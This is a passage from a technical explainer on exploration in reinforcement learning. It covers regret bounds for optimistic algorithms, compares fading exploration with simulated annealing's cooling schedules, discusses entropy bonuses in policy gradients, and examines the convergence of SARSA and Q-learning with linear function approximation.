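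*Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, October 2026) removed the remaining logarithms from the leading term of the regret bound. Standard bonuses are large enough to rule out underestimates for every pair in every episode at once. This puts a permanent factor of ln K into the bonus, and that factor carries over into the regret. The paper's model-based algorithm, MORE-UCBVI, lets the logarithm shrink as visits accumulate. Some estimates may then fall slightly below the true values, so the algorithm with the tightest worst-case bound is not strictly optimistic. The proof limits the total effect of these errors on the regret instead of ruling them out.

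In the same month, *Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xue and Zheng, 2026) improved UCB-Bernstein, the 2018 algorithm with the refined bonus. The new version, UCB-Bernstein+, has the same leading term but a much smaller additional term. UCB-Hoeffding is the 2018 algorithm with the simpler bonus. The table compares these algorithms on the small task, leaving out constants and logarithms.

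| Algorithm | Leading term of the regret bound | Steps before it dominates |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-Hoeffding (2018) | √(H⁴SAT) | it is the only term |
| UCB-Bernstein (2018) | √(H³SAT) | 400 million |
| UCB-Bernstein+ (2026) | √(H³SAT) | 20 million |
| Q-EarlySettled-LowCost (2025) | √(H²SAT) | 200 billion |
| MORE-UCBVI (2026) | √(H²SAT) | 20 million |

An algorithm with a better leading term can still have a worse bound for a realistic run. The bound for UCB-Hoeffding is lower than the one for Q-EarlySettled-LowCost for about the first two billion steps. Logarithms also matter, because the additional term for MORE-UCBVI contains (ln K)², which multiplies the 20 million steps by several hundred thousand.

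The leading term need not depend on the length of the episode if the transition probabilities are the same at every step and an episode's total reward is at most 1. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) proves a bound of √(SAK) up to logarithms, the same as for contextual bandits, where actions don't affect later states. The additional term is of order S⁸A³, or 800 million for the small task, and whether this term can be much smaller is an open question.

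These are worst-case bounds. If the best action in each state is better than the others by a clear gap, the regret of optimistic Q-learning grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2025) proves a bound for UCB-Hoeffding in which each suboptimal state-action pair contributes in inverse proportion to its own gap. Earlier bounds used the smallest gap in the whole task for every pair. The Boltzmann schedule for unmodified Q-learning also does better with larger gaps, but its bound still grows as a power of the number of steps.

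### Low regret is not GLIE

UCB1 has logarithmic regret without being GLIE. Because ln t grows without limit, the agent eventually returns to any arm it has neglected, so UCB1 satisfies infinite exploration. But UCB1 involves no randomness. If A always gave a reward of 0.5 and B always gave 0.6, the sequence of pulls would be fixed in advance, and at infinitely many steps the agent would pull A with probability 1. These steps become rarer, which is enough for low regret, but the probability of a non-greedy action doesn't converge to zero.

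GLIE doesn't ensure low regret. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 1/ln n (capped at 1) is GLIE in a bandit, but its regret grows like n/ln n. In the two-armed problem, its exploration adds about 3,900 to its regret over the first million pulls, about fifteen times UCB1's regret. Schedules that decay more slowly can bring the growth arbitrarily close to linear.

Low regret doesn't require accurate estimates of bad actions. Over T steps, an optimistic agent typically tries a clearly worse action only about log T times, just often enough to stop preferring it. R-MAX eventually stops exploring altogether. It doesn't refine its estimate of a state-action pair after the first m samples, and it leaves the optimistic initial value in place for any pair it never needed to learn about.

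| Method | Does exploration end? | What the theorem promises |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with ε = c/n(s), communicating MDP | No | Q* and optimal behaviour in the limit, with no time bound |
| UCB1 | No | Logarithmic regret in bandits |
| R-MAX and Delayed Q-learning | Yes | Near-optimal behaviour at all but polynomially many steps, with probability 1 − δ |
| Optimistic Q-learning | The run has a fixed length | Regret of order √T, with probability 1 − p |

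Thompson sampling uses randomness to direct exploration. In an MDP, the agent draws one complete set of plausible rewards and transition probabilities at the start of each episode and follows the best policy for that draw throughout the episode. A poorly known region looks attractive in some draws, so the agent sometimes heads there, and it keeps following the same policy rather than deciding at every step whether to explore, as an epsilon-greedy agent does. Zamir and colleagues list OPSRL, an optimistic version of Thompson sampling, among the algorithms whose regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

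### What optimism costs

An optimistic agent needs a visit count for every entry in its table, which is easy to keep, and a bound on the rewards, which the designer may not know. If the bound is too low, the agent may value unknown actions less than known ones. For example, an R-MAX agent that has learned that A gives a reward of 0.5, and assumes that no arm gives more than 0.4, never tries B. A bound that is too high still makes the agent explore, but it slows learning. The bonus is proportional to the bound, so the number of visits needed to shrink the bonus to a given size grows with the square of the bound.

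Even with the right bound, the bonuses in the theorems are very large. In the small task with ten states, two actions and H = 10, a run of a million steps visits each table entry 5,000 times on average. With c = 1 and p = 0.05, the UCB-Hoeffding bonus after 5,000 visits is about 2, when no value can exceed 10. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about two million visits to that entry. Zhang, Xue and Zheng set the logarithmic factor ι to 1 for all the algorithms in their experiments. The theorems don't cover bonuses that small, but with them UCB-Bernstein+ had the lowest regret of four model-free algorithms on random tasks with up to 15 states and ten actions, and its regret looked roughly logarithmic.

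Visit counts also stop being informative when states rarely repeat. A robot that sees through a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so nearly every state is new and gets the full bonus, even if it differs from a familiar one only in the lighting. To explore usefully, the robot has to judge how well its experience of similar states applies to the current one, which it can't do with a table of counts. Kearns and Singh left such large state spaces to future work.

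## How does fading exploration differ from simulated annealing?

Simulated annealing is a random search for the lowest point of a known cost function. It starts at a high temperature to avoid getting stuck in a poor solution, and the search becomes less random as the temperature falls. Fading exploration also moves from random choices to nearly greedy ones, and the Boltzmann formula comes from the same physics. However, an agent with a table of Q-values explores to get data, not to avoid getting stuck, and its exploration fades for reasons that have little to do with finding the optimum.

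### How annealing works

Simulated annealing imitates a solid that cools so slowly that it freezes in its lowest-energy arrangement (Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, *Simulated Annealing*, 1992). The search moves among a finite set of candidate solutions, such as the possible routes of a travelling salesman. Each candidate has a cost and a set of neighbours. At each step, the search picks a neighbour at random and uses the Metropolis rule, from 1953, to decide whether to move there. If the neighbour's cost is no higher than the current candidate's, the search moves. If the cost is higher by Δ, the search moves with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is the temperature.

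For example, take three states in a row: L with a cost of 1, H with a cost of 4, and G with a cost of 0. The search proposes a move left or right with equal probability, and a proposal that would leave the row has no effect. A search that accepts only improvements never leaves L, because L's only neighbour, H, has a higher cost.

At a fixed temperature T, the long-run share of time that the search spends in a state follows the Gibbs distribution, which is proportional to exp(−cost/T). With T = 1, the search spends 72 per cent of its time at G, 27 per cent at L and 1 per cent at H. With T = 0.2, it spends 99.3 per cent at G, but only in the very long run. Starting from L, it takes about 80 steps on average to reach G at T = 1 and about 13 million at T = 0.2. Annealing starts hot and cools slowly to combine the speed of a high temperature with the accuracy of a low one.

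### How slowly must it cool?

Hajek answered this in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988). The depth of a local minimum is the smallest climb that lets the search get from there to a global minimum. Let d* be the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not global. The probability that the search is at a global minimum tends to 1 if and only if the temperature goes to zero and

Σ exp(−d*/T(t)) = ∞

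Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis explain the condition with the Borel–Cantelli lemma. Each attempt to escape the deepest local minimum that is not global succeeds with a probability of order exp(−d*/T). If these probabilities have a finite sum, the attempts may all fail.

In the three-state example, L is the only trap. The search must climb from 1 to 4 to leave it, so d* = 3. Under the schedule T = c/ln(1 + t), exp(−3/T) equals (1 + t)^(−3/c). The table shows searches that start at L at step 1.

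| | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−3/T) at step t | (1 + t)^(−1.5) | 1/(1 + t) |
| Sum over all steps | 1.61 | infinite |
| Searches that have not reached G after 1,000 steps | 68% | 20% |
| After a million steps | 67% | 3.6% |
| Searches that never reach G | 67% | none |

With c = 2, nearly all the searches that succeed do so early, so running the others longer hardly helps. With c = 3, every search eventually succeeds, though some take very long.

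A search that has reached G can leave it. Leaving requires a rise of 4, so with c = 3 the probabilities of leaving have a finite sum and the departures eventually stop. With c = 4 or more, the search leaves G infinitely often, but less and less frequently. The theorem allows this because it only concerns the probability of being at a global minimum at step t. A GLIE agent likewise takes non-greedy actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently.

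Tang and Zhou (2021), in *Simulated Annealing from Continuum to Discretization*, study a version for smooth functions, in which the search moves downhill with random noise added. The same kind of threshold applies to schedules of the form T = E/ln t. If E exceeds the critical depth E*, the probability of still being more than δ above the minimum shrinks at least about as fast as t^(−r), where r is the smaller of δ/E and ½(1 − E*/E). With a critical depth of 3 and δ = 1, r is largest at E = 5, where it equals 0.2. Reducing the bound by a factor of ten then takes 100,000 times as many steps.

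Practitioners usually cool much faster than Hajek's condition allows. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis describe a large set of tests of one such schedule, which lowered the temperature by a constant factor at each step. Annealing beat the best traditional methods for dividing a graph in two by at most about 5 per cent with the same computing time, but it consistently did worse than a specialised algorithm on the travelling salesman problem.

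### The same sum with different quantities in it

The resemblance to exploration schedules is real. Infinite exploration also requires a sum of probabilities to be infinite, and for Boltzmann exploration those probabilities are exponential in a difference divided by the temperature. The bound by Singh and colleagues, written as a temperature, and Hajek's condition are

τ ≥ C(s)/ln n(s) and T ≥ d*/ln(1 + t)

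If C(s) and d* are both 3, then both temperatures must still be about 0.43 at the 1,000th visit or step.

But C(s) is the difference between the highest and lowest estimates in one state, whereas d* is the height of a barrier between two solutions. An agent choosing among actions faces no barrier, because it can pick any of them directly. If L, H and G were the arms of a bandit and the agent knew their costs, it would pull G immediately. The annealer has to pass through H because it moves only between neighbours and compares only two costs at a time.

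Cooling too fast can trap an annealer at L even if every objective value it has looked up is correct. It can leave a Boltzmann agent stuck on the worse arm only if the agent's estimates are wrong. An agent with correct estimates can set the temperature to zero immediately without losing any reward.

### What if nothing is left to learn?

An annealer normally has the exact cost function from the start and still needs its temperature. An agent that has Q* needs no exploration.

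This comparison may seem unfair, because Q* contains the answer, whereas a cost function only gives the cost of each candidate. A closer match is an agent that knows the rewards R and the transition probabilities P but has not yet worked out what to do. This agent needs no randomness either, because it can start from any table of Q-values and repeatedly replace each entry with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. This update is a contraction, so when γ is 0.9, 22 rounds are enough to reduce the largest error to a tenth of its initial value.

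The three-state landscape becomes an MDP if the agent can go left, go right or stay, and if each reward is minus the cost of the state it enters. With γ = 0.9, going right from L is worth −4, because the agent pays 4 to enter H and nothing after that. Staying at L for one more step is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.6. A greedy agent with the correct values therefore walks straight over H at zero temperature. Its values include what lies beyond the barrier, and the Metropolis rule only looks at the next state's cost. (With γ below 0.75, the agent would prefer to stay at L forever. That would be the right decision for an agent that cares so little about later costs.)

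The agent can do this only because it has a table with an entry for every state. Simulated annealing is meant for problems with too many possibilities to fit in a table, such as a travelling salesman problem with 30 cities, which has about 4 × 10³⁰ possible routes.

Simulated annealing needs no heat when there is only one minimum, but a learning agent may need to explore even when there is only one optimum. If H had a cost of 0.5 instead of 4, the row would slope down from L to G, and a search at zero temperature would reach G in four steps on average. In the two-armed problem, an agent that pulls the better arm B with probability p earns 0.5 + 0.1p on average, a straight line that peaks at p = 1. The greedy agent still often ends up on the worse arm because it doesn't know which way the line slopes.

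### What if the temperature never falls?

Q-learning finds Q* even if the agent acts at random forever, because it stores its answer in a table, independently of what the agent is doing. An annealer's answer is its current state. At a constant temperature of 1 it keeps moving between states, and when stopped after a long run it is in the wrong one 28 per cent of the time.

One objection is that the annealer can store the best state it has visited. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis recommend this and point out that it undermines the case for cooling. Under a logarithmic schedule that meets Hajek's condition, the proven bound on the probability of never having visited a global minimum shrinks like a power of the number of steps. At a constant temperature, or even in a completely random walk, it shrinks exponentially. In the three-state example, a random walk gets from L to G in six steps on average,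 much sooner than a search at T = 1.

They don't conclude from these bounds that random walks are better, because the constants are so large that the bounds can't even prove that annealing beats checking every candidate. A random walk is impractical for large problems. Hajek analysed a problem made of N independent copies of a small three-state problem, which has 3^N states, or about 3.5 billion for N = 20. At a suitable constant temperature that depends on N, the expected time to reach the optimum grows only polynomially with N. The search needs a nonzero temperature on this problem, but the temperature doesn't have to fall. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis found no convincing theoretical argument for preferring a falling temperature to a constant one. Hajek and Sasaki had taken up the question in *Simulated annealing: to cool or not* (1989), which treats annealing as a search that accepts any move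 that worsens the solution by less than a threshold and draws a new random threshold each time.

An annealer can find the optimum without cooling if it remembers the best state it has visited, because evaluating a state once gives its exact objective value. The two methods still differ, because a learning agent would learn very little from remembering its best reward. An arm that returned 1 on one lucky pull may have a lower average reward than an arm that always returns 0.5. The agent therefore has to try the same action many times, even when no barrier separates it from the best action.

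### Why exploration fades

A learning agent usually loses reward when it tries a bad action, because its trials count towards its performance, whereas simulated annealing loses only computing time on a bad candidate. Fading exploration reduces the agent's loss per step towards zero. It also removes the bias in SARSA's estimates and lets the agent's behaviour settle.

In tabular Q-learning, the Bellman update is a contraction with exactly one fixed point, so escaping local optima is not one of the reasons to explore. The greedy agent that has abandoned arm B is stuck because it never updates B's entry, not because it has reached a local optimum. Its table does not satisfy the Bellman equation, and one exact update would correct B's entry.

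The noise in Q-learning's updates does nothing useful, and the step sizes have to average it out. Annealing adds noise on purpose.

### A barrier made of exploratory moves

On a long chain with a single clock, the length of the chain acts like a barrier. Each attempt to make the d exploratory moves to the far end succeeds with probability (ε/2)^d, which equals exp(−d/T) if we define T as 1/ln(2/ε). The agent is certain to reach the end only if the sum of exp(−d/T(t)) is infinite, which is Hajek's condition with d in place of d*.

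Even here, the agent crosses the chain to get data. Once it has collected the large reward often enough, its estimates make "forward" the greedy action, and it can cross without exploring. In simulated annealing, by contrast, the barrier in the cost function stays the same height no matter how often it is crossed. The agent can also avoid the chain's barrier by keeping separate counters for each state or by exploring optimistically.

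### When a falling temperature does smooth the way

Some reinforcement-learning methods do optimize an objective that may have poor local optima. A policy-gradient method stores the policy as adjustable numbers and repeatedly changes them in the direction that most increases the expected return. Designers often add an entropy bonus, a reward of τ times the entropy (a measure of randomness) of the action probabilities, and often lower τ during training.

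Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) separated entropy's effect on the shape of the objective from its effect on the data an agent collects in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*. Their agent started in one corner of a five-by-five grid, with a good reward in another corner and a worse one in a third. They computed the gradient exactly, so the agent had nothing to gain from more data. About 25 per cent of random starting policies still ended at the worse reward, but none did with an entropy bonus that faded during training. Around the worse solution, the original objective was almost flat and fell slightly in every direction they tried, while the objective with the bonus rose in many directions.

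Ahmed and colleagues trained simulated walking robots with different amounts of noise in their actions. For two of them, Hopper and Walker, noisier policies ended with average rewards two to eight times higher than the least noisy ones. For a third, HalfCheetah, the noise made little difference to the final reward or to the shape of the optimisation landscape. Ahmed and colleagues compare fading entropy to methods that first optimise a smoothed version of a problem and then gradually restore the details, which is close to the purpose of annealing.

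A small example from DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, makes it possible to calculate the effect. There are two states, left and right. Switching between them costs 2, staying on the left costs 1 and staying on the right costs nothing. The policy can't tell the states apart. It chooses "right" with the same probability θ in both. With γ = 0.8 and a 60 per cent chance of starting on the left, the expected discounted cost works out as

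5.4 + 7.8θ − 12θ²

The best policy is θ = 1, with a cost of 1.2. But the cost rises from θ = 0 to θ = 0.325, so a method that follows the slope downhill from any smaller θ ends at θ = 0, with a cost of 5.4. Moving right has a cost of 2, and so does moving back, so a move to the right lowers the total cost only if the agent then stays there. Near θ = 0, the probability of choosing "right" m times is of the order of θ^m, so sequences with two or more such choices don't affect the slope at θ = 0. DeWeese and Qu therefore call the gradient myopic. They instead choose a fixed policy at random and evaluate it for k steps in a row.

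An entropy bonus also works in this example. The bonus subtracts 5τ times the entropy of the choice from the cost, since 1/(1 − γ) is 5. The poor minimum disappears for any τ above about 0.49. At τ = 0.5, the only minimum is at θ = 0.998, and lowering τ to zero from there takes the policy to θ = 1. As in annealing, the falling temperature gets the search away from a poor solution, even though the costs here are known exactly.

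### When entropy only adds speed

The trap in that example exists because the policy has to treat both states alike. A table with separate action probabilities for each state removes that constraint. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that, with such a table, exact gradients and Boltzmann-style action probabilities, the policy's shortfall from optimal falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of updates. No entropy bonus is necessary, but the agent must have some chance of starting in every state.

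The three-state MDP shows why the starting states matter. Suppose the policy is to stay at L and go left from H. Going right once from L is then worth −13, compared with −10 for staying, so the gradient at L favours staying. The policy has to improve first at H, where the agent should go right. The gradient at H reflects this if the agent sometimes starts there, but it is almost zero if the agent always starts at L and almost never reaches H. DeWeese and Qu confirm that poor exploration can create such stopping points even when the agent can tell all the states apart. This may explain part of the 25 per cent in the grid experiment, where every run began in the same corner.

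Long plateaus may explain some of the rest. In an example from Mei and colleagues, three actions give rewards of 5, 4 and 4, and the policy picks the best one with probability 0.002. Its expected reward is almost 1 below optimal, but the gradient's length is only about 0.0024, so the policy hardly changes. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) notes that in larger tasks the method can take exponentially long, or longer, to make substantial progress.

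Entropy shortens these plateaus. Mei and colleagues show that with a constant τ, the distance to the best policy for the regularised objective shrinks exponentially with the number of updates, which is impossible without the entropy bonus. But that policy is still partly random, so τ must eventually fall for the agent to act optimally. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) shows that a policy's shortfall is at most τ/(1 − γ) times an average distance between that policy and the Boltzmann policy for its own values. If the two coincide, the policy is already the best one for the regularised problem, which helps explain why learning has no suboptimal points to get stuck at when the policy is unrestricted.

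Entropy doesn't generally remove every obstacle. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it usually doesn't make the objective concave, meaning free of dips between any two points, unless τ is unreasonably large. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024) write in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* that noise in the policy smooths a rough landscape but also moves the objective further from the original problem.

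*Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (2026) draws directly on physics to propose a schedule for such methods that lowers the temperature slowly while rewards vary a lot and faster once they stabilise. On a simulated humanoid robot, the standard automatic method first lowered the temperature too quickly and later had to raise it again, while the new schedule lowered it steadily.

How the temperature falls can also decide which of several optimal policies the agent ends with. Suppose two actions are equally good, but the first leads to a state with two optimal actions and the second to a state with only one. The entropy bonus makes the first action worth γτ ln 2 more. Dividing by τ and exponentiating gives odds of 2^γ in favour of the first action, and these odds don't change as τ goes to zero. With γ = 0.9, the agent ends up choosing the first action 65 per cent of the time.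 Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by computing the values at a second temperature that falls faster than the one used to choose actions. The agent then ends up choosing all optimal actions equally often, much as a slowly cooled annealer is equally likely to end at any global minimum.

### Annealing with unknown costs

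An annealer that has to estimate its objective from noisy samples needs both data and a way out of local minima. *Convergence rate of a simulated annealing algorithm with noisy observations* (Bouttier and Gavra, 2017) considers aircraft trajectories whose fuel use depends on uncertain weather. At each step, the algorithm runs fresh simulations to estimate the objective for both the current and the proposed candidate. It converges if the temperature falls slowly enough and the number of simulations at step k grows like k^α, for any α above zero. The most efficient choice is α = 2, which means about a million simulations per candidate at step 1,000.

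This algorithm handles the two problems separately. It reduces uncertainty by taking samples and uses the temperature to escape local optima that aren't global. As the search goes on, the number of samples rises and the temperature falls. If there are no such optima, the algorithm still has to take samples, but the temperature can fall faster, and the bound on the total work needed for an accuracy of e drops from exponential in 1/e to roughly (1/e)³.

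Baldassi, Maccheroni and colleagues (2020), in *Ergodic Annealing*, combine the two tasks more closely. Their Macau algorithm applies the Metropolis rule to running averages of the payoffs observed so far and updates only the average of the option it has just chosen. They conjecture that, at a fixed temperature, both the share of time the algorithm spends on each option and the probability that it chooses each option at a given step converge to the Gibbs distribution for the true payoffs. They prove neither conjecture, and neither covers the version in which the temperature falls.

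In simulations, the cooled version did almost as well as ordinary annealing with known costs. On 1,000 random network-design problems, the two methods found the same solution 322 times, and their costs differed by 4.66 per cent on average. On 2,000 travelling-salesman problems with 30 to 90 cities, the cooled version, which had to learn the travel times, did at least as well as ordinary annealing on 995, with an average deviation of 1.90 per cent from the better of the two routes.

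Good results on these problems don't rule out failure on others. In the two-armed problem, suppose B has an average of 0 after an unlucky first pull and A has an average of 0.5. The Macau algorithm then accepts a proposed switch to B with probability exp(−0.5/T). If the temperature T falls by a constant factor at regular intervals, as in the original annealing method, these probabilities have a finite sum, and the algorithm may never try B again. Baldassi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates in their simulations did not converge to the true payoffs, although the payoff of the chosen solution approached the optimum.

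### "Fundamentally the same"?

In *Reannealing of Decaying Exploration Based On Heuristic Measure in Deep Q-Network*, Wang and Vinel (2020) state that decaying exploration is "fundamentally the same" as tuning the temperature in simulated annealing. They apply this idea to agents that estimate Q-values with a neural network, resetting the exploration rate to a high value when an agent seems stuck in a poor local optimum. In a case study on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, they found that this could speed up training and lead to a better policy.

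The claim is more plausible for neural networks than for tables, since a network's training objective can itself have poor local optima. Wang and Vinel's method borrows its schedule from annealing, but the benefits they describe come mostly from better data. A stuck agent keeps collecting similar experience and learns little from it. Random actions take it to unfamiliar states, where its estimates are worse and it has more to learn. Wang and Vinel also give regret as the reason for letting exploration fade, and they note that the Bellman equation has only one solution.

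## What is left of the guarantees with neural networks?

When states rarely repeat, an agent has to estimate the value of a new state from its experience of similar ones. It can do this by computing every Q-value from a limited set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that all states share. A neural network may have billions of weights, but most of the theory concerns the linear case, in which

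Q(s, a) = w₁x₁(s, a) + w₂x₂(s, a) + … + w_M x_M(s, a)

The features x₁ to x_M are fixed numbers that describe the state and action, such as a robot's distance from a wall. Learning changes only the weights. At each step, the agent adds

α × [target − Q(s, a)] × x(s, a)

to them, where the targets for Q-learning and SARSA are the same as before. A table is the special case with one feature per state-action pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. In every other case, an update for one pair also changes the estimates for other pairs. Infinite exploration then no longer ensures that Q-learning finds Q*, and no theorem shows that GLIE is enough for SARSA.

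### One update changes many estimates

A simplified version of a 1996 example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy has two states with one action each and no rewards, so all true values are zero. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 ends the run. A single weight w gives both estimates, w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. The estimates can match the true values exactly, with w = 0.

If w starts at 1 and γ = 0.9, the estimates are 1 and 2, and the exact targets are 1.8 and 0. If the agent could store both targets, the largest error would fall from 2 to 1.8, as the contraction guarantees. But if it fits w to the target for state 1 alone, w becomes 1.8 and the estimate for state 2 rises to 3.6. Computing the targets is still a contraction, but fitting the weights to them can enlarge the errors by more than the contraction shrinks them.

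With a small step size, the outcome depends on how often the agent updates each state. An update in state 1 changes w by +0.8αw, and one in state 2 changes it by −4αw. If state 1 gets more than five sixths of the updates, w grows without limit. If the agent simply runs through the task, it visits both states equally often and w goes to zero.

Exploration determines what proportion of the updates each state-action pair receives. In a table, these proportions affect only the speed of learning, as long as none is zero. In a neural network, the estimates share weights, so the proportions can also determine whether the estimates converge and what they converge to. The risk is greatest for off-policy methods, whose targets may rely on actions that the agent seldom takes. Baird showed in 1995 that linear Q-learning can diverge even under a fixed rule for choosing which states to update.

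### SARSA can keep switching policies

SARSA evaluates the actions the agent actually takes, which protects it from divergence but not from switching endlessly between policies. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (2000), Gordon proved that the weights of linear SARSA eventually stay within a bounded region. They may never settle at a point, as an example he published in 1996 shows.

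Each episode starts with a choice between two actions, U and L, which both give zero reward. U leads to a state where the reward is −2, L leads to one where it is −1, and then the episode ends. There is no discounting. U and L each have their own weight, but the two later states share one estimate, v. With a table, the agent would soon learn to choose L.

With the shared estimate, v is an average of −2 and −1, weighted by how often the agent takes U and L respectively. If ε is 0.1, v tends to −1.95 while U is greedy and to −1.05 while L is greedy. In both cases, the estimates for U and L move towards v, because v is the agent's only estimate of what follows. Each policy therefore leads to a tie between the two actions, and noise determines which is greedy next.

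Suppose L is greedy and all three estimates are near −1.05. Eventually, noise puts U ahead. The agent now mostly receives −2, so v falls. The agent updates the greedy action's estimate more often, so that estimate follows v down faster than the other's. U drops below L, then L drops below U, and the two keep alternating while v heads for about −1.5. If chance then lifts v above both estimates while L is greedy, L's estimate rises faster, so L stays greedy and the estimates climb back towards −1.05.

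Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2023), in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, reproduced this behaviour with a mixture of uniform and Boltzmann action selection. At a temperature of 0.01, the estimates kept oscillating. Making the rewards ten times smaller, which has the same effect as raising the temperature to 0.1, stopped the oscillation. With rewards four times larger, the estimates oscillated but did not diverge. According to Gordon's earlier work, shrinking step sizes only slow the oscillation.

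Gordon's proof assumes a fixed ε and a policy that changes only between episodes. Within an episode, SARSA then evaluates one fixed policy, and its average update pulls the weights towards the point for that policy. A finite task has finitely many greedy policies, so a large enough ball contains all of these points, and outside a somewhat larger ball every policy's update pulls inwards. But 20 states with two actions each allow about a million greedy policies, and the ball must contain the points for all of them. Gordon says the bound is too loose to give much reason to believe that the estimates are useful. If only a few policies are ever greedy after an initial period, the same argument would give a much tighter region.

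### Smoothness against greediness

SARSA's weights converge to a single point if the policy changes smoothly enough as the weights change. Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008) proved this in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* for policies with a fixed amount of uniform exploration, and later published a corrected version. They measure smoothness by a Lipschitz constant C, where moving the weights by a distance d changes each action's probability by at most Cd.

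For a fixed policy, the average update pulls the weights towards a fixed point with a strength of at least c. When the weights move, however, the policy changes and the updates change with it. This disturbance is at most λ times the weights' distance from the final solution, where λ is proportional to C. The squared distance D then satisfies

dD/dt ≤ −2(c − λ)D

so the weights converge if λ is smaller than c.

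For SARSA to approximate Q*, exploration has to fade, but this raises C and may lower c, which is the wrong direction for both. Zhang and colleagues give C = (1 − ε)/τ for the mixed policy, measured with respect to the Q-values. In Rummery and Niranjan's original robot experiments, the temperature fell from 0.05 to 0.01, which raises 1/τ from 20 to 100. Exact epsilon-greedy choice has no finite C. The other constant, c, may shrink as ε falls because the agent gets less data on the actions it rarely takes. Melo and colleagues see "little hope" of meeting the smoothness condition as exploration approaches zero.

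Their theorem doesn't say how small C must be, but a later paper gives an explicit condition. Kim and Laber (2026), in *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA*, require Cλ′ to be smaller than the pull of the average update, where

λ′ = (b + 2r) m (2 + 1/(1 − ρ))

for rewards between 0 and b, weights within a distance r of zero, m actions, and a Markov chain whose distance from its long-run distribution is at most ρ^t after t steps. Take b = 1, r = 10, m = 2 and ρ = 0.9, which gives λ′ = 504. With ten weights, features of length at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the pull can't exceed 0.19 in every direction. C must therefore be below 0.0004, and with ε = 0.1 and the formula above, the temperature must be above 2,300. No two estimates can differ by more than 20, so the agent never picks an action with a probability above 50.2 per cent. SARSA then converges, but to the values of an agent that practically flips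 coins.

Zhang and colleagues drop the limit on C but again prove convergence only to a region. They allow the policy to change at every step, force the weights to stay inside a large ball, and prove a rate at which SARSA approaches a smaller ball within it. This result is informative only if the product of C and the size of the rewards is small. They acknowledge that the smaller ball can still be large compared with other quantities in the task, and that the theorem doesn't establish how well the resulting policy performs.

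Kim and Laber improve a different part of the algorithm, the step size. Their implicit update uses the new weights instead of the old ones when it computes the current estimate Q(s, a). Solving for the new weights gives the ordinary update with a step size of

α/(1 + α‖x‖²)

where ‖x‖ is the length of the feature vector. If that length is 1 and α is 2, an ordinary update overshoots a fixed target by as much as it was off before. The implicit update has a step size of 2/3 and leaves a third of the error. On cliff walking and a taxi task, the ordinary algorithms got much worse above step sizes of about 1.0 and 0.8, while the implicit versions remained stable at 2. The finite-time bounds for implicit SARSA allow much larger steps than those for ordinary SARSA, but they keep the smoothness condition, so the conflict with greediness remains.

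### Q-learning can stay bounded and still be wrong

Melo and colleagues also give a condition under which linear Q-learning converges with a fixed learning policy. For every setting of the weights and in every direction, the average squared size of the features of the actions the agent takes must exceed 2γ² times that of the features of the greedy actions. If all feature vectors have the same length, this is possible only for γ below 0.71. For a table with two actions it requires γ below 0.5, although tabular Q-learning converges for every γ below 1. The condition is therefore far from necessary, and Melo and colleagues say that it will seldom hold in practice. Kim and Laber assume the condition without the factor of two in their bounds for Q-learning and cite the 2008 paper for convergence, so their bounds rest on a weaker condition than the corrected one.

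More recent work lets the policy depend on the weights. Meyn proved in 2024 that unmodified linear Q-learning stays bounded under a policy that mixes a little uniform exploration with Boltzmann choice at an inverse temperature of

β = κ/max(1, ‖w‖)

where κ is a constant and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Once that length exceeds 1, doubling all the weights leaves the action probabilities unchanged. With an ordinary Boltzmann policy, growing weights would make the agent greedier. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this can become a feedback loop, in which the agent exploits its own approximation errors and the weights grow further.

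The theorem nevertheless requires ε to be small and κ to be large, which makes the policy close to greedy. The agent then nearly always takes its highest-rated action, which is the action used in Q-learning's target. Its data therefore match its targets, as in the two-state example with equal visits, and very large weights shrink on average.

Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) also proved the first convergence rates for this setting, in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*. They bound the average squared length of the weights by a constant plus a shrinking multiple of its starting value. Their method shows that tabular Q-learning converges to Q*, but for linear Q-learning it shows only that the weights approach a bounded set. The later paper adds rates that hold with probability one and with high probability, also only for the distance to such a set.

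A bounded set may contain several end points, even if the features can represent Q* exactly. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) constructs a task with two states, two actions and γ = 0.75 in which the agent minimises a cost. The two features are Q* itself and the Q-function for a different cost function, so the weights (1, 0) represent Q* exactly. But under nearly greedy behaviour there is a second stable solution close to (0, 1).

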